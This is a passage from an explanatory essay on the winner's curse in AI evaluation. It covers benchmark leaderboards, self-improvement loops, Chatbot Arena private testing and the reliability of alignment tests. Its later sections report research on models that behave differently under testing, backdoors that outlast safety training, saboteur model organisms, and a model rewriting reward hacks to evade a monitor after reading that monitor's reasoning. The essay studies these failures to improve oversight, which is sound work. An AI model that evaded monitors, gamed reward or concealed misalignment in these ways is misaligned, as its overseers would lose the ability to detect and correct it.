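| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 95.9 | 76.5 |

The gap between the last two columns is the *winner's curse*, a term from the study of auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The office chose the system with the top score, and that system is more likely to have had good luck than bad. Both would have been equally likely if the office had named a system in advance.

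Choosing the top scorer is still the office's best option here, because no other candidate has a higher expected value. It gains 5 points over a random pick. But the best of the 100 systems would typically be worth about 80, and there is roughly an 8% chance that the top scorer is below average.

Testing more systems improves the choice slowly. Going from 100 systems to 1,000 raises the winner's true value by 1.5 points and its score by 5.8, so the overstatement grows faster than the benefit. Improving the test can help more. If all the error were luck with the questions, a test four times as long would cut the variance of the error to a quarter. The winner among 100 systems would then have a true value of about 77.6, higher than that of the winner among 1,000 on the shorter test.

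### When a few errors are enormous

These gains depend on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what heavy-tailed errors do to selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

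Kwa and colleagues considered accepting only candidates whose score exceeds some threshold t, and then raising t. They proved that if the errors have a heavy enough tail, the true values have a much lighter one, and the two are independent, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

Under very strict selection, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, which is no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail shrinks fast enough, as a bell curve's does, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates instead rises without limit as selection gets stricter.

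The difference arises because an extreme score under bell curves most likely comes from a good system with some luck, while with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from an ordinary system with one very large error.

Suppose an evaluator ranks agents by their profit in a simulated shop. The agents' skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. Profit measures skill exactly, except that one agent in a hundred sets off an accounting bug that credits the agent with somewhere between $10,000 and $1 million. With 10 agents, the bug probably doesn't occur, and the winner is on average about $1,390 better than a typical agent. With 100 agents, there is a 63% chance that at least one sets off the bug, and the winner's average advantage in skill falls to about $920. With 1,000 agents, around ten set it off, the agent with the largest false profit wins, and the average advantage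 is close to zero.

Capping scores wouldn't necessarily help. If triggering the bug were enough to score 100% on an ordinary exam, the agents that did so would tie for first place, and the evaluator would again be choosing among agents of average skill.

Some evidence suggests that the reward models used in training don't have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them, one small and one medium-sized. Rewards for 16,000 sequences written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text with very high rewards and found nothing extreme enough to matter. But their mathematics for the case without this problem assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they think is untrue in practice. They also warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

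### Why nobody can correct a rank

The formula for the winner's true value can also be used to correct every score, a method statisticians call *shrinkage*. It moves each score towards the average, and moves it further when the errors are large. To use it, the office needs the scores, the average and spread of the field, and an estimate of the size of the errors.

A rank gives none of these. The office could guess from "first of 100" that the winner scored about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the test. But its true value could be anywhere from average to 2.5 standard deviations above, depending on how strongly test scores correlate with true value, which the ranking doesn't include.

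The correction can also change which system the office should choose. Suppose A scores 90 on a short test whose errors have a standard deviation of 7, and B scores 88 on a long one whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. With the same average of 70 and the same spread of true values as before, shrinkage lowers A's estimate to about 75 and B's to about 84. The office should then choose B, but someone who saw only the ranking would choose A.

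### How inflated are real leaderboards?

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, November 2026) estimates the winner's curse on public leaderboards using results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks drawn from 12 code repositories. Its snapshot from February 2026 has 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold. Two entries, both built on Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first with 79.2%.

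Nobody can rerun the benchmark with 500 new tasks of the same kind, so Xu and colleagues simulated this using the existing 500. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all 173 entries on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full 500. They did this 5,000 times and averaged the excess. Smaller samples are noisier, so they multiplied the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, to match the noise of the full test.

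Samples of 500, the more obvious choice, would work badly when entries are nearly tied, because the result would depend too much on small leaderboard gaps that are partly luck. In smaller samples, the extra noise outweighs these gaps, so nearly tied entries have almost equal chances of winning.

The leaders' score was inflated by an estimated 0.90 points, so their corrected score is 78.3%. The correction is estimated for each position on the list, whichever system holds it, and was 0.60 points for third place. The leaders' advantage over the third entry therefore shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. During 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points.

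The same samples show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third entry came first 26% of the time. A *rank interval* is the range of places an entry occupied in most samples. At the 80% level, the interval ran from first to sixth for both leaders and from fifth to 21st for the two entries tied for ninth.

Xu and colleagues then grouped the entries into *tiers*. They went down the list, adding entries to a tier as long as all the intervals in it shared at least one place. The leading tier contains 13 of the 173 entries, because all 13 intervals include sixth place. It grows to 24 entries with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. The test gives little reason to prefer one of the 13 to another, so a buyer could reasonably choose among them by price or by how they fail.

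They applied the method to 14 benchmarks in all, and the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeded one point on seven benchmarks, and 12 of the 14 had more than one entry in the leading tier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Estimated inflation | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
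| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.54 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

The two largest figures come from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. It is also small when the leader is far ahead, as on Tau2 Telecom, because a system with a large lead didn't need luck to win.

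To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, each time picking the winner on one half and rescoring it on the other. Winners' scores were 2.38 points too high on average before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. These figures are larger than the ones in the table partly because scores from half a benchmark are noisier than scores from all of it.

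They also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, so they knew each entry's true score. The correction cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error in an individual winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points. Shrinking the scores therefore removes most of the average overstatement, but a reader still can't tell how lucky a particular winner was.

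The method also accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variation in a system's answers to the same question or for any training on the test questions.

### Selecting again and again on the same questions

The inflation can be much larger when someone reuses one small test to decide which version to keep. Many AI systems now improve themselves this way. A language model rewrites its own instructions, tries each rewrite on a set of questions, keeps the best one if it beats the current version, and repeats the process. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the results with small Qwen models, which produced four rewrites per round for tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

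When 16 questions were used to choose rewrites, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600 unused ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

One cause is that most rewrites make things worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current version, depending on the setting. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by e, and the noise in its measured effect has a standard deviation of e. The loop will accept it by mistake about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is too high by 1.53e on average, so the logged gain averages about half of e even though accuracy fell by e.

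Starting from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0. Hu and Tang found similar results with GEPA, a widely known program for improving instructions. Starting from its own best version and using 16 questions, GEPA recorded improvements of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. (GEPA's developers report their published results on separate test questions, so this doesn't discredit those.)

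An inflated score doesn't always mean a bad choice. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 questions as with 256, perhaps because it could try many more candidates with the same resources when each test was smaller. On one task, though, the simpler loops gained more with the larger set, and the smallest model's real improvement was 24 points instead of 14. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the final results.

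Hu and Tang could also test shrinkage, because the loops' logs contain the outcome on every question. In one set of runs with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other rewrites was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6. Shrinkage couldn't remove the inflation that builds up over many rounds. To measure that, they set aside 64 questions and used them only to compare the starting version with the current one. This removed the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points, which is as large as a typical gain. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred such questions. They recommend that studies of self-improvement report a score on unused questions along with its standard error.

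People who tune a model's prompt on a benchmark before reporting its score run into the same problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. They compared the usual practice of reporting the best prompt's own score with SIREN, a method that repeatedly splits the questions, uses one part to weight the prompts, and scores them on the other. The usual practice gave scores 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. It correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

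The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value comes from SIREN's own weighting rule. This rule gives a prompt that scores ten percentage points higher only about 1.1 times the weight, so the reference is close to the average of all the prompts. A simpler method in the same study is to pick the best prompt on one part of the questions and score it on the other. This gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the usual results, and that difference is probably a better estimate of the winner's curse here.

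### When the developer chooses first

To estimate how much selection has inflated a score, a reader needs to know how many candidates there were, but developers can test systems that never appear on the list. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see the scores, and publish only the model they chose to release. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and traced 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, but none to academic laboratories.

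Singh and colleagues tested how much this could help by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

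LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The simulation drew the variants' scores from a bell curve, and the result depended on the spread the researchers had chosen for it. LMArena calculated that the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points. It added that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any company could use them. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

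LMArena's figure is plausible for identical copies. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating would vary by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 copies would be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or 14 points.

But companies don't normally test identical copies. Suppose 27 variants differ in their appeal to voters with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 6. The best-scoring variant would be about 42 points above the average one, and only 3 or 4 of those points would be luck. The rest would be a real advantage with Arena's voters. LMArena regards this as a benefit of private testing, because it helps companies find their best models. Private testing also gives a company an advantage over any competitor that enters only one version. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, a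 weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way.

LMArena has since changed its rules to deal with the luck. Under its policy published in September (LMArena, 2025), a score from votes cast before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies may still test several variants, and the leaderboard still lists only publicly available models. Singh and colleagues had asked for every variant's score to be published permanently, which would let readers see how many candidates a company had chosen from and how widely their scores varied.

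### Llama 4

In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released differed from the version ranked on LMArena. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a model that anyone could download, but gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of it, which ranked second. The downloadable model ranked 32nd a week after the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

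LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, it dropped from second place to fifth. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

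Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But the leaderboard had no note saying that the results didn't apply to the model people could download. A Meta executive separately denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

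The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the list had almost the same score, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of 101 at its launch, based on an index of many benchmarks. People who downloaded Maverick because it had ranked second got a respectable model, but not the version that voters had liked.

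### What a fresh test can and can't remove

More votes would not have exposed the Llama 4 problem. Voters would probably have continued to prefer the experimental version's style, so its score would have stayed high. A new test corrects for a lucky score because the same luck won't recur, but a system its developer has tuned to the measure will also do well on the next test of the same kind.

In the housing office's example, the errors had a variance of 48. Suppose 16 of that comes from luck with the questions and 32 from a lasting mismatch, because some systems suit the style of the public test better than they suit tenants' letters. The best of 100 systems scores 90. On a fresh set of questions from the same source, it would score about 85. Its true value would still be only 75, so the office would be wrong to think that the second test had fully corrected for the winner's curse.

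Training on data from a leaderboard can create this kind of mismatch. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't prove that the same gain is possible on Arena itself. It does show that a model can improve greatly on one style of test without improving much elsewhere. Retraining a model until it passes a safety test carries a similar risk.

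Research on other decisions shows how large the remaining error can be. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined programs that predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each city and send people where their predicted chances are best. Researchers often use the same kind of prediction to estimate how many more people will find work. In a simulation by Bastani and colleagues where no assignment could beat a random one, this method still produced an estimated gain of about 60%. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they found in one leading journal, 53 had estimated benefits from predictions in this way.

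A common defence is to choose the assignments with one half of the data and evaluate them with the other. Bastani and colleagues prove that large false gains can remain, because the predictions from both halves can be wrong in the same direction. Two AI judges that both favour long answers would cause the same problem on a leaderboard, however many new questions they marked. Splitting the data works for a plain average over a fixed list of options, so Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues could use it to check benchmark scores. The split corrects the estimate of how a system would do on more questions like those in the benchmark, which may not be what the buyer needs to know.

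The housing office can reduce both kinds of error by taking a few systems from the leading tier, in the versions it would buy, and having its clerks mark their answers to real letters. Picking the best of five on those marks would create a new, smaller winner's curse, so the office should expect the winner to do slightly worse in use than it did in this test.

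## Can an alignment test pick out an aligned system?

Some of the most serious decisions about AI may rest on a pass or a fail, the coarsest kind of summary. Before releasing a new system or using it to help develop the next generation, a company wants to know whether the system is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended, even in situations nobody tested. An alignment test looks for evidence that the system is not aligned. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in simulations of a leading AI company.

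A developer who tries candidates until one passes such a test is selecting by proxy, as the housing office did when it picked the top scorer. Here, though, the proxy is only a pass or a fail.

### What a pass is worth

AI safety researchers debated a thought experiment about this question in 2025. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned system. A system trained using an idea picked at random from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail.

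Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The rule is easier to use with odds. The *base rate*, the share of candidates that are aligned before any test, is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An aligned system is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even. A fail leaves much less doubt, since only 10 of the 820 systems that fail, or 1.2%, are aligned.

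If the developer discards every system that fails and trains a new one on another random idea, it will need to train about 5.6 systems on average to get one that passes, since 18% of them pass (1/0.18 ≈ 5.6).

Nobody knows these numbers for real systems, and they could be far worse. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and an aligned system is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The developer could add more tests of the same quality, but a system would have to pass seven tests in total, all with independent errors, to have a better than 50% chance of being aligned. If each test passes 80% of aligned systems and 40% of misaligned ones, the developer would need about 270 candidates, on average, to find one that passes all seven.

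### When two tests share a blind spot

In the original example, passing a second test of the same quality would multiply the odds of alignment by nine again, raising the chance from 50% to 90%. This requires the two tests' errors to be independent, so that a misaligned system that passes the first test is no more likely than other misaligned systems to pass the second. If the tests agree about every system, passing the second leaves the chance at 50%.

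Real pairs of tests probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a share *c* of misaligned systems fools both tests for the same reason, and each of the rest fools each test independently with probability *q*. The share that passes both is

c + (1 − c)q²

The table keeps each test's overall error rate at 10% and assumes that the tests' mistakes about aligned systems are independent.

| Misaligned systems that fool both tests for the same reason | Misaligned systems that pass both | Chance that a system passing both is aligned |
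|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 83% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |

In the last row, the second test makes things slightly worse, because it catches no more misaligned systems than the first but wrongly rejects some aligned ones.

Engineers have long known that a shared weakness can cancel the benefit of a backup. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety systems of underground physics experiments, points out that even a small common cause can account for most joint failures when each barrier is otherwise reliable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if they were independent, and in 10% of cases if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai tentatively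 conclude that many of the methods they examined share ways of failing. They did not include safety tests in that analysis, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

Using several AI models as testers may not make the tests independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research by Nogueira and others in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same checks far more often than they would by chance. Taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. This evidence is about programming errors, so the overlap between alignment tests could be larger or smaller.

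Tests that only observe behaviour can also miss the same misaligned systems. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if systems may act differently when they detect a test, a finite set of behavioural tests can only place a system in a group whose members behave alike under those tests, and this group may include misaligned systems. A developer who wants tests with independent errors therefore has a reason to combine behavioural tests with tools that examine a model's internal computation.

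### Discarding failures and training them away

The developer can also use the test during training, by penalising the system whenever it fails. This can give a much worse result than discarding systems that fail, although it sounds like a more efficient version of the same method.

The thought experiment assumes that any misaligned system that fails the test needs only a tiny change to pass it. Training would tend to make that change, because it removes the penalty without the larger changes needed to make the system aligned. Of the 900 misaligned systems in every 1,000, the 810 that would have failed would then pass as well. If all 100 aligned systems also pass, the chance that a passing system is aligned falls back to the 10% base rate. Discarding the systems that fail avoids this because it only removes detectably misaligned systems from the pool, without changing any system.

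Nobody can be certain that training would find the tiny change, but experiments have produced similar results. Qureshi describes work by the researcher Owain Evans in which changes to training made misaligned models look almost entirely aligned on ordinary tests. The misalignment often returned when a request resembled the setting where the model had learned it. One model, trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes, generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a request mentioned the sea.

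In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Training that used the trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples. Safety training by someone who didn't know the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five sizes. Training on known failures can therefore improve a system's results on any test that covers only those failures, while leaving unknown ones in place.

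### What repeated attempts do to the test

If every candidate really is an independent draw from the same list, the first to pass is 50% likely to be aligned, however many were tried before it. The pass mark stays the same, unlike the top score, which depends more on luck as the number of candidates grows.

But real attempts are related. The same people think of most of the ideas, which may all fail for the same reason. Suppose the 10% base rate is an average of two possibilities that are equally likely at the start, that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. A first candidate that passes is still 50% likely to be aligned. But if five candidates have already failed, the developer has reason to suspect that none of the ideas work, and the next candidate is only 34% likely to be aligned if it passes. After ten failures, that probability is 19%.

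Developers also learn from failures and rarely choose their next idea at random. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a system in many ways during its development. When an audit finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and changes the method. Anthropic acknowledges that each round selects somewhat for systems that get past the audits, since the developer stops as soon as one does. It thinks a developer with excellent versions of many different tests might plausibly go through thousands of rounds without much harm, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could produce a system that evades them. These estimates are judgments, and Anthropic adds that they depend on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

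In the thought experiment, even a moderate loss of test quality would make a pass much weaker evidence of alignment. If repeated adjustments raised the share of misaligned systems that pass from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing system is aligned would fall from 50% to 25%.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment that measured how much a detector's feedback can help someone evade it. Anthropic has an automatic monitor that looks for *reward hacks*, ways of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Anthropic took records of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every hack often enough to report a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds,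 about 40% of the hacks were no longer caught that often. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hostile because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

To limit the pressure on its tests, Anthropic separates them by purpose, as machine-learning researchers do with data. When an audit or a monitor finds a problem, the company builds a simple test that recreates it and uses that test to try out remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a separate source. The company keeps the audits and monitors themselves out of this process. Anthropic admits that some pressure remains, because their findings still influence what it changes. Mistakes can also break this separation. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's private reasoning.

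### When a test is better used in training

A response to the thought experiment, also from 2025, objects that discarding failures isn't always better than training on the test. After a pass, the odds of alignment are the base odds multiplied by the strength of the test:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on the test usually weakens it, but may also produce more aligned systems. In the example, the test multiplies the odds that a system is aligned by nine, so discarding systems that fail raises the chance of getting an aligned one from 10% to 50%. Even if training on the test made it worthless, the developer would do better by training on it if that raised the base rate above 50%, say to 60%.

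This could happen if a system's goals are easy to shape early in training and hard to change later. A test that a capable system could easily fool might then do more good if used to train a weak one. A company that can afford only one large training run may also care more about that run's chance of success than about having a good test at the end, because it can't discard the run and start again.

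According to the same response, a better option than either, for a developer who can afford many cheap runs, is to use the test to find out which ideas are bad. Suppose one idea in ten always works and the rest never do. If the test's errors are independent from run to run, an idea whose systems pass in three runs is 99% likely to be one that works. That condition may be hard to meet, since systems trained in the same way are likely to fool a test in the same way.

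Both sides accept Bayes' rule but disagree about how training on the test would change the two quantities in it. Someone who expects this training to teach systems to hide misalignment should keep the test out of training, while someone who expects early training to shape a system's goals may do better to train on it. A developer with several independent tests can train on some and keep the others for the final check.

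### Looking right and being right

Another argument, from a debate about whether AI systems could take over alignment research, suggests that the base rate could be astronomically low. The post *alignment mvp* proposes building a system just aligned and capable enough to help align more capable ones, partly on the grounds that "evaluation is often easier than generation". People could then check ideas from the system that they couldn't have come up with themselves.

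Critics answered by counting possible proposals. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ documents that are 10,000 bits long. Suppose, for illustration, that 2²⁰⁰ of them would look like promising proposals to a human reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ would actually work. Each halving of the possibilities takes one bit of selection, so choosing a document that looks promising takes 9,800 bits, and choosing one that works takes another 100. Further selection for looking promising can't supply those last 100 bits, because all the remaining documents already look promising.

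A more careful reviewer would help, but perhaps not enough. If five years of scrutiny reduced the number of convincing proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, we would still need 50 bits of evidence. A pass in the original thought experiment provides about 3.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of nine), so getting 100 bits would take 32 such tests with independent errors.

The main reply to this counting argument is that nobody picks documents at random. If the argument held, almost all convincing human research would be wrong too, however able the researchers. Someone honestly trying to solve a problem makes mistakes, but seldom produces one of the vast number of documents that are convincing and useless. How a proposal was produced can therefore supply the missing bits of information.

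The reply shows that counting possible documents is a poor way to estimate the base rate, since it would be a strange coincidence if they were all equally likely. But it is less reassuring when the process that produces the candidates is aimed at winning the reviewer's approval. If an AI system is trained to write proposals that reviewers like, there is no particular reason to expect it to favour proposals that work, except where reviewers can tell the difference. The same is true of a system trained until it passes an alignment test.

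The remaining disagreement is about how often reviewers can tell the difference. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and defenders of delegation think much alignment research may be similar. Critics compare it to philosophy, where flawed arguments have convinced experts for long periods. Both sides cite cryptography. Recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, but researchers took decades to learn which attacks a cipher has to withstand, and they still can't prove that the standard ciphers are secure.

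### How many misaligned systems does the test catch?

The thought experiment assumes that the developer knows the test catches 90% of misaligned systems. This share is the test's *sensitivity*, and the developer can learn little from a pass without knowing it. The table shows the chance that a passing system is aligned, if 90% of aligned systems pass.

| Sensitivity | If 1% of candidates are aligned | If 10% are | If 50% are |
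|---|---|---|---|
| 35.5% | 1.4% | 13% | 58% |
| 58% | 2.1% | 19% | 68% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 50% | 90% |
| 99% | 48% | 91% | 99% |

A 97% pass rate on an alignment test's scenarios doesn't give the test's sensitivity either, because a test that misses most misalignment would also produce high pass rates. Canale gives a formula for the resulting error. If developers have found and corrected C failures, U remain hidden, and an audit finds a share *p* of the hidden ones, the estimated alignment will be C/(C + pU), while the true figure is C/(C + U). With 80 corrected failures, 20 hidden ones and an audit that finds half of those, the estimate is 89% and the true figure is 80%. If the audit raises no false alarms, the estimate can't be lower than the true figure.

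To measure sensitivity, researchers need systems they know are misaligned, so they make some on purpose. These are called *model organisms*, after the animals biologists use to study disease. The two lowest sensitivities in the table come from the largest such collection described here, *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

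Naming a hidden behaviour is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so a pass-or-fail test might do better. But the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly suspect a model that had none.

Sensitivity also varied widely between kinds of misalignment. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17. Sensitivity also depended on how the models were trained. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model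 organism* (2026) found similar variation in models with planted biases on clinical questions. Three methods that use a model's internal computation all helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.

Some tests have only been shown to distinguish a model told to act aligned from one told to act misaligned, which is much easier than picking out an aligned system. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test of misalignment on which GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The paper concludes that the questions accurately measure "obvious forms of misalignment". But a system that gives the approved answers and acts differently would also score below 1%.

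Measuring a test's sensitivity can also show where in the process evidence is lost. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and kept two harmless ones for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from the five models. A human researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to judge the models, and classified all five correctly.

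The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual transcripts, it almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but this evidence disappeared when it combined results from thousands of transcripts, because all five models also misbehaved in other, less serious ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

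The three saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and three is too few to show that the audit catches most saboteurs. An audit that catches only 37% of them would still catch all three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of saboteurs, researchers would have to test it on 29 misaligned models and catch every one, or on 299 to show that it catches at least 99%.

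*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names validation, which means finding out whether an audit missed anything, as one of the two major challenges for alignment audits. Anthropic recommends having researchers who know all the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests need improving. If they fail, Anthropic regards that as only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many possible misaligned models they didn't try.

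## How well does a short summary predict what a system will do?

Buyers often have more information than a pass mark or a ranking, such as a few test scores, a page of description, or the system's own account of how it behaves. These summaries are useful only if they predict behaviour the buyer hasn't seen. Researchers test this by holding back some of what they know about a system and trying to predict it from the summary.

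### Filling in a table of scores

Suppose three models take three tests, except that nobody has run Yew on the coding test.

| | Reading | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Pine | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Yew | 40 | ? | 20 |

Oak's and Pine's coding scores are both three quarters of their reading scores, so a reasonable guess for Yew's missing coding score is 30. *Matrix completion* makes such guesses for a whole table at once. It finds one number per model and one per test whose products come as close as possible to the known scores. Here the numbers are 4, 3 and 2 for the models and 20, 15 and 10 for the tests, so Yew's missing score is 2 × 15 = 30.

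Now suppose Yew takes the coding test and scores 50. Fitting the table now takes two numbers per model instead of one. The second number represents coding ability, and is 2 for Yew and 0 for the other models. It is multiplied by 10 on the coding test and by 0 on the other tests, which adds the missing 20 points to Yew's predicted coding score. Nobody could have worked out Yew's second number from its reading and mathematics scores. They would have needed its score on another test that depends on the same ability.

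In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) applied this method to the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Companies and leaderboards had published only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, or 23%. To find out how many numbers are needed to summarise a model's scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them with one number per model, then two, then more. Two numbers per model gave the smallest errors.

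The first number measures general ability, since stronger models tend to do better on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Two components also explained more than 90% of the variance in every block of the table without gaps. This is weaker evidence because the blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five components can always describe the differences between six models exactly.

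Their program, BenchPress, first converts each percentage *s* to ln(s/(100 − s)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 90%. It then puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each missing score as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

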